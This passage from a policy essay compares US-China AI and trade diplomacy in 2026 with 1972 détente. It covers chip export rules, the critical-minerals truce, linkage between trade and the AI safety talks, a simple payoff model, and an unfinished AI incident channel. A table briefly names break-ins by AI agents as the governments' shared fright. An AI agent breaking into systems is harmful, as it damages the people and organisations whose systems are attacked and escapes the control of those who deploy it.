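Dodge and Hochberg's argument that AI is an industrial contest is a stronger objection to numerical limits, which would restrain much more than weapons, than to a narrow agreement, which would let the contest continue. Throughout détente, the United States and its allies kept restricting sales of advanced technology to the Soviet Union through a committee called CoCom. McGuire similarly proposes that the United States and China discuss only safety while Washington tightens its export controls. But Beijing may refuse to keep the subjects separate, as it did at Geneva.

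### The summits of 1972 and 2026

By late 2026 Washington and Beijing had a relationship that resembled détente in some respects, as the table shows.

| | United States and Soviet Union, 1972 | United States and China, 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Shared fright | The Cuban missile crisis, ten years earlier | Break-ins by AI agents, but no comparable crisis |
| Balance | Rough parity in missiles | American lead of several months in AI and a large lead in chips |
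| What Washington wanted | Help over Vietnam | Critical minerals and farm sales |
| What its rival wanted | Grain, technology and recognition as an equal | Fewer chip controls and stable trade |
| Pressure before the summit | Mining of Vietnamese harbours, two weeks ahead | New chip controls, three days ahead |
| Result on the main technology | Signed limits on missiles and missile defences | An AI incident channel that was not yet working |

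Trump and Xi had agreed a trade truce in Busan, South Korea, in October 2025. According to The Business Times' *US chip curbs force Xi Jinping to weigh response before Trump summit* (2026), the truce came with a tacit understanding that Washington would hold off on new technology restrictions while China kept critical minerals flowing. American officials complained that Chinese magnets were arriving too slowly, and on 16 November 2026 the US Commerce Department issued its new rule.

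The rule requires a licence to ship advanced chips to Singapore, Malaysia, Thailand, Indonesia and Brazil, because Washington thinks chips sent there might reach China. It also closes off much of the rental market. *China-US tech tensions flare ahead of Trump-Xi talks* (2026) reported that data centres anywhere in the world will need a licence to provide large amounts of advanced computing power to companies with headquarters in China, though these companies can still rent from data centres inside the United States. The Institute for Progress, a Washington think tank, had forecast that rented overseas centres would supply nearly a third of China's advanced computing power by the end of 2027, so the rule could hurt China a great deal if officials enforce it.

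Beijing called the rule contrary to the consensus between the two sides and threatened countermeasures, while Washington said it closed loopholes. The dispute resembles the quarrels over the Basic Principles, since each government claims to be keeping an understanding that neither has published. The Shenzhen summit may have added another source of trouble. According to the Chinese account in The Straits Times, Trump and Xi agreed to write an action plan for a "constructive relationship of strategic stability". If Beijing takes "stability" to mean no new chip controls and Washington takes it to mean regular meetings, they will soon accuse each other of bad faith.

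Xi reacted much as Brezhnev had in 1972. He welcomed Trump at the airport, and China's account of the talks did not mention chips. On 24 November China extended its suspension of a ban on selling gallium, germanium and antimony to the United States (The Straits Times, *China extends pause on US minerals ban to maintain truce*, 2026). A Chinese trade researcher called this a sign of goodwill (Global Times, *China extends suspension of dual-use item export control on strategic metals*, 2026). But the extension lasts only until 27 January 2027, and Bonnie Glaser of the German Marshall Fund said China had kept its general licensing rules and its ban on sales to American military users (VOA, *China extends suspension period for its ban on export of critical minerals*, 2026). On 25 November Washington announced plans for a 20 per cent tariff on Chinese goods.

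Domestic politics could undo the arrangement, as it did in the 1970s. The Commerce Department said the Treasury and the National Security Council had written the chip rule, according to The Business Times' *US to curb Chinese access to AI chips*. The Treasury also leads the AI talks. Trump said his officials were in two camps: "One wants to be friendly with China and one wants to have a blowup". A bill before Congress would restrict sales of chipmaking equipment to China, and analysts expect Democrats to press for stricter controls when the new Congress meets in January. Like Jackson and Vanik, members of that Congress could take away something the other side thought the president had promised.

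### Is this linkage, and does it help?

Trading minerals for restraint on chips is linkage in Kissinger's deliberate sense, although China has used it at least as skilfully as the United States. China imposed the minerals ban in December 2024 in retaliation for chip controls, and can restore it by letting the suspension expire. Washington has tried to do the reverse of linkage by keeping chip controls out of the AI safety talks.

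AI safety and trade are more loosely linked. The two governments held their September talks on AI within their trade consultations, but neither has said publicly that progress on one depends on progress on the other. Because the two sets of talks share negotiators, meetings and deadlines, a breakdown in trade could easily stop the AI talks too. R Street objects that a finance ministry should not set technical norms for AI safety, and might produce binding commitments simply because a summit needs results. But the trade talks gave the governments a place to discuss AI when they had no other.

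Linkage can make a weak agreement hold. Suppose a government would gain 5 units by secretly breaking an AI agreement and lose 3 units of future benefit if the agreement then ended. The government would break the agreement. Suppose it would gain 4 units by breaking the trade truce but lose 10, so it keeps the truce. If breaking either agreement ends both, the government would still gain 5 units by breaking the AI agreement but would lose 13. Even breaking both at once would gain it only 9, so it keeps both.

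The same link can destroy an agreement that would have lasted by itself. If a government would gain 1 unit and lose 3 by breaking an incident channel, it has no reason to break it, so linking the channel to trade adds nothing. But if a new tariff or an act of Congress ended the trade truce, the linked channel would end too. If there were a 30 per cent chance of that each year, the channel would have only about a one in three chance of lasting three years, however useful both governments found it.

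A hard agreement, such as one to delay publishing the weights of models with dangerous hacking skills, might therefore need to include trade benefits. China would be giving up something its companies value, and the United States could offer access to some chips in return. McGuire would object that this helps China catch up, and the chip access would have to be limited enough that Washington still gained from the exchange.

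The incident channel does not need that support, and being on the same schedule as the trade talks puts it at risk. HeadTopics' *US Tightens AI Chip Exports to China as Trump Meets Xi* cites people familiar with the talks who said that in mid-November the channel was still not operating and officials were relying on direct contacts with each other. The trade truce expires on 10 January 2027. If the two governments gave the channel its own staff and a short written agreement before then, someone would still be there to answer a warning after the truce expired, whatever happened to the tariffs.
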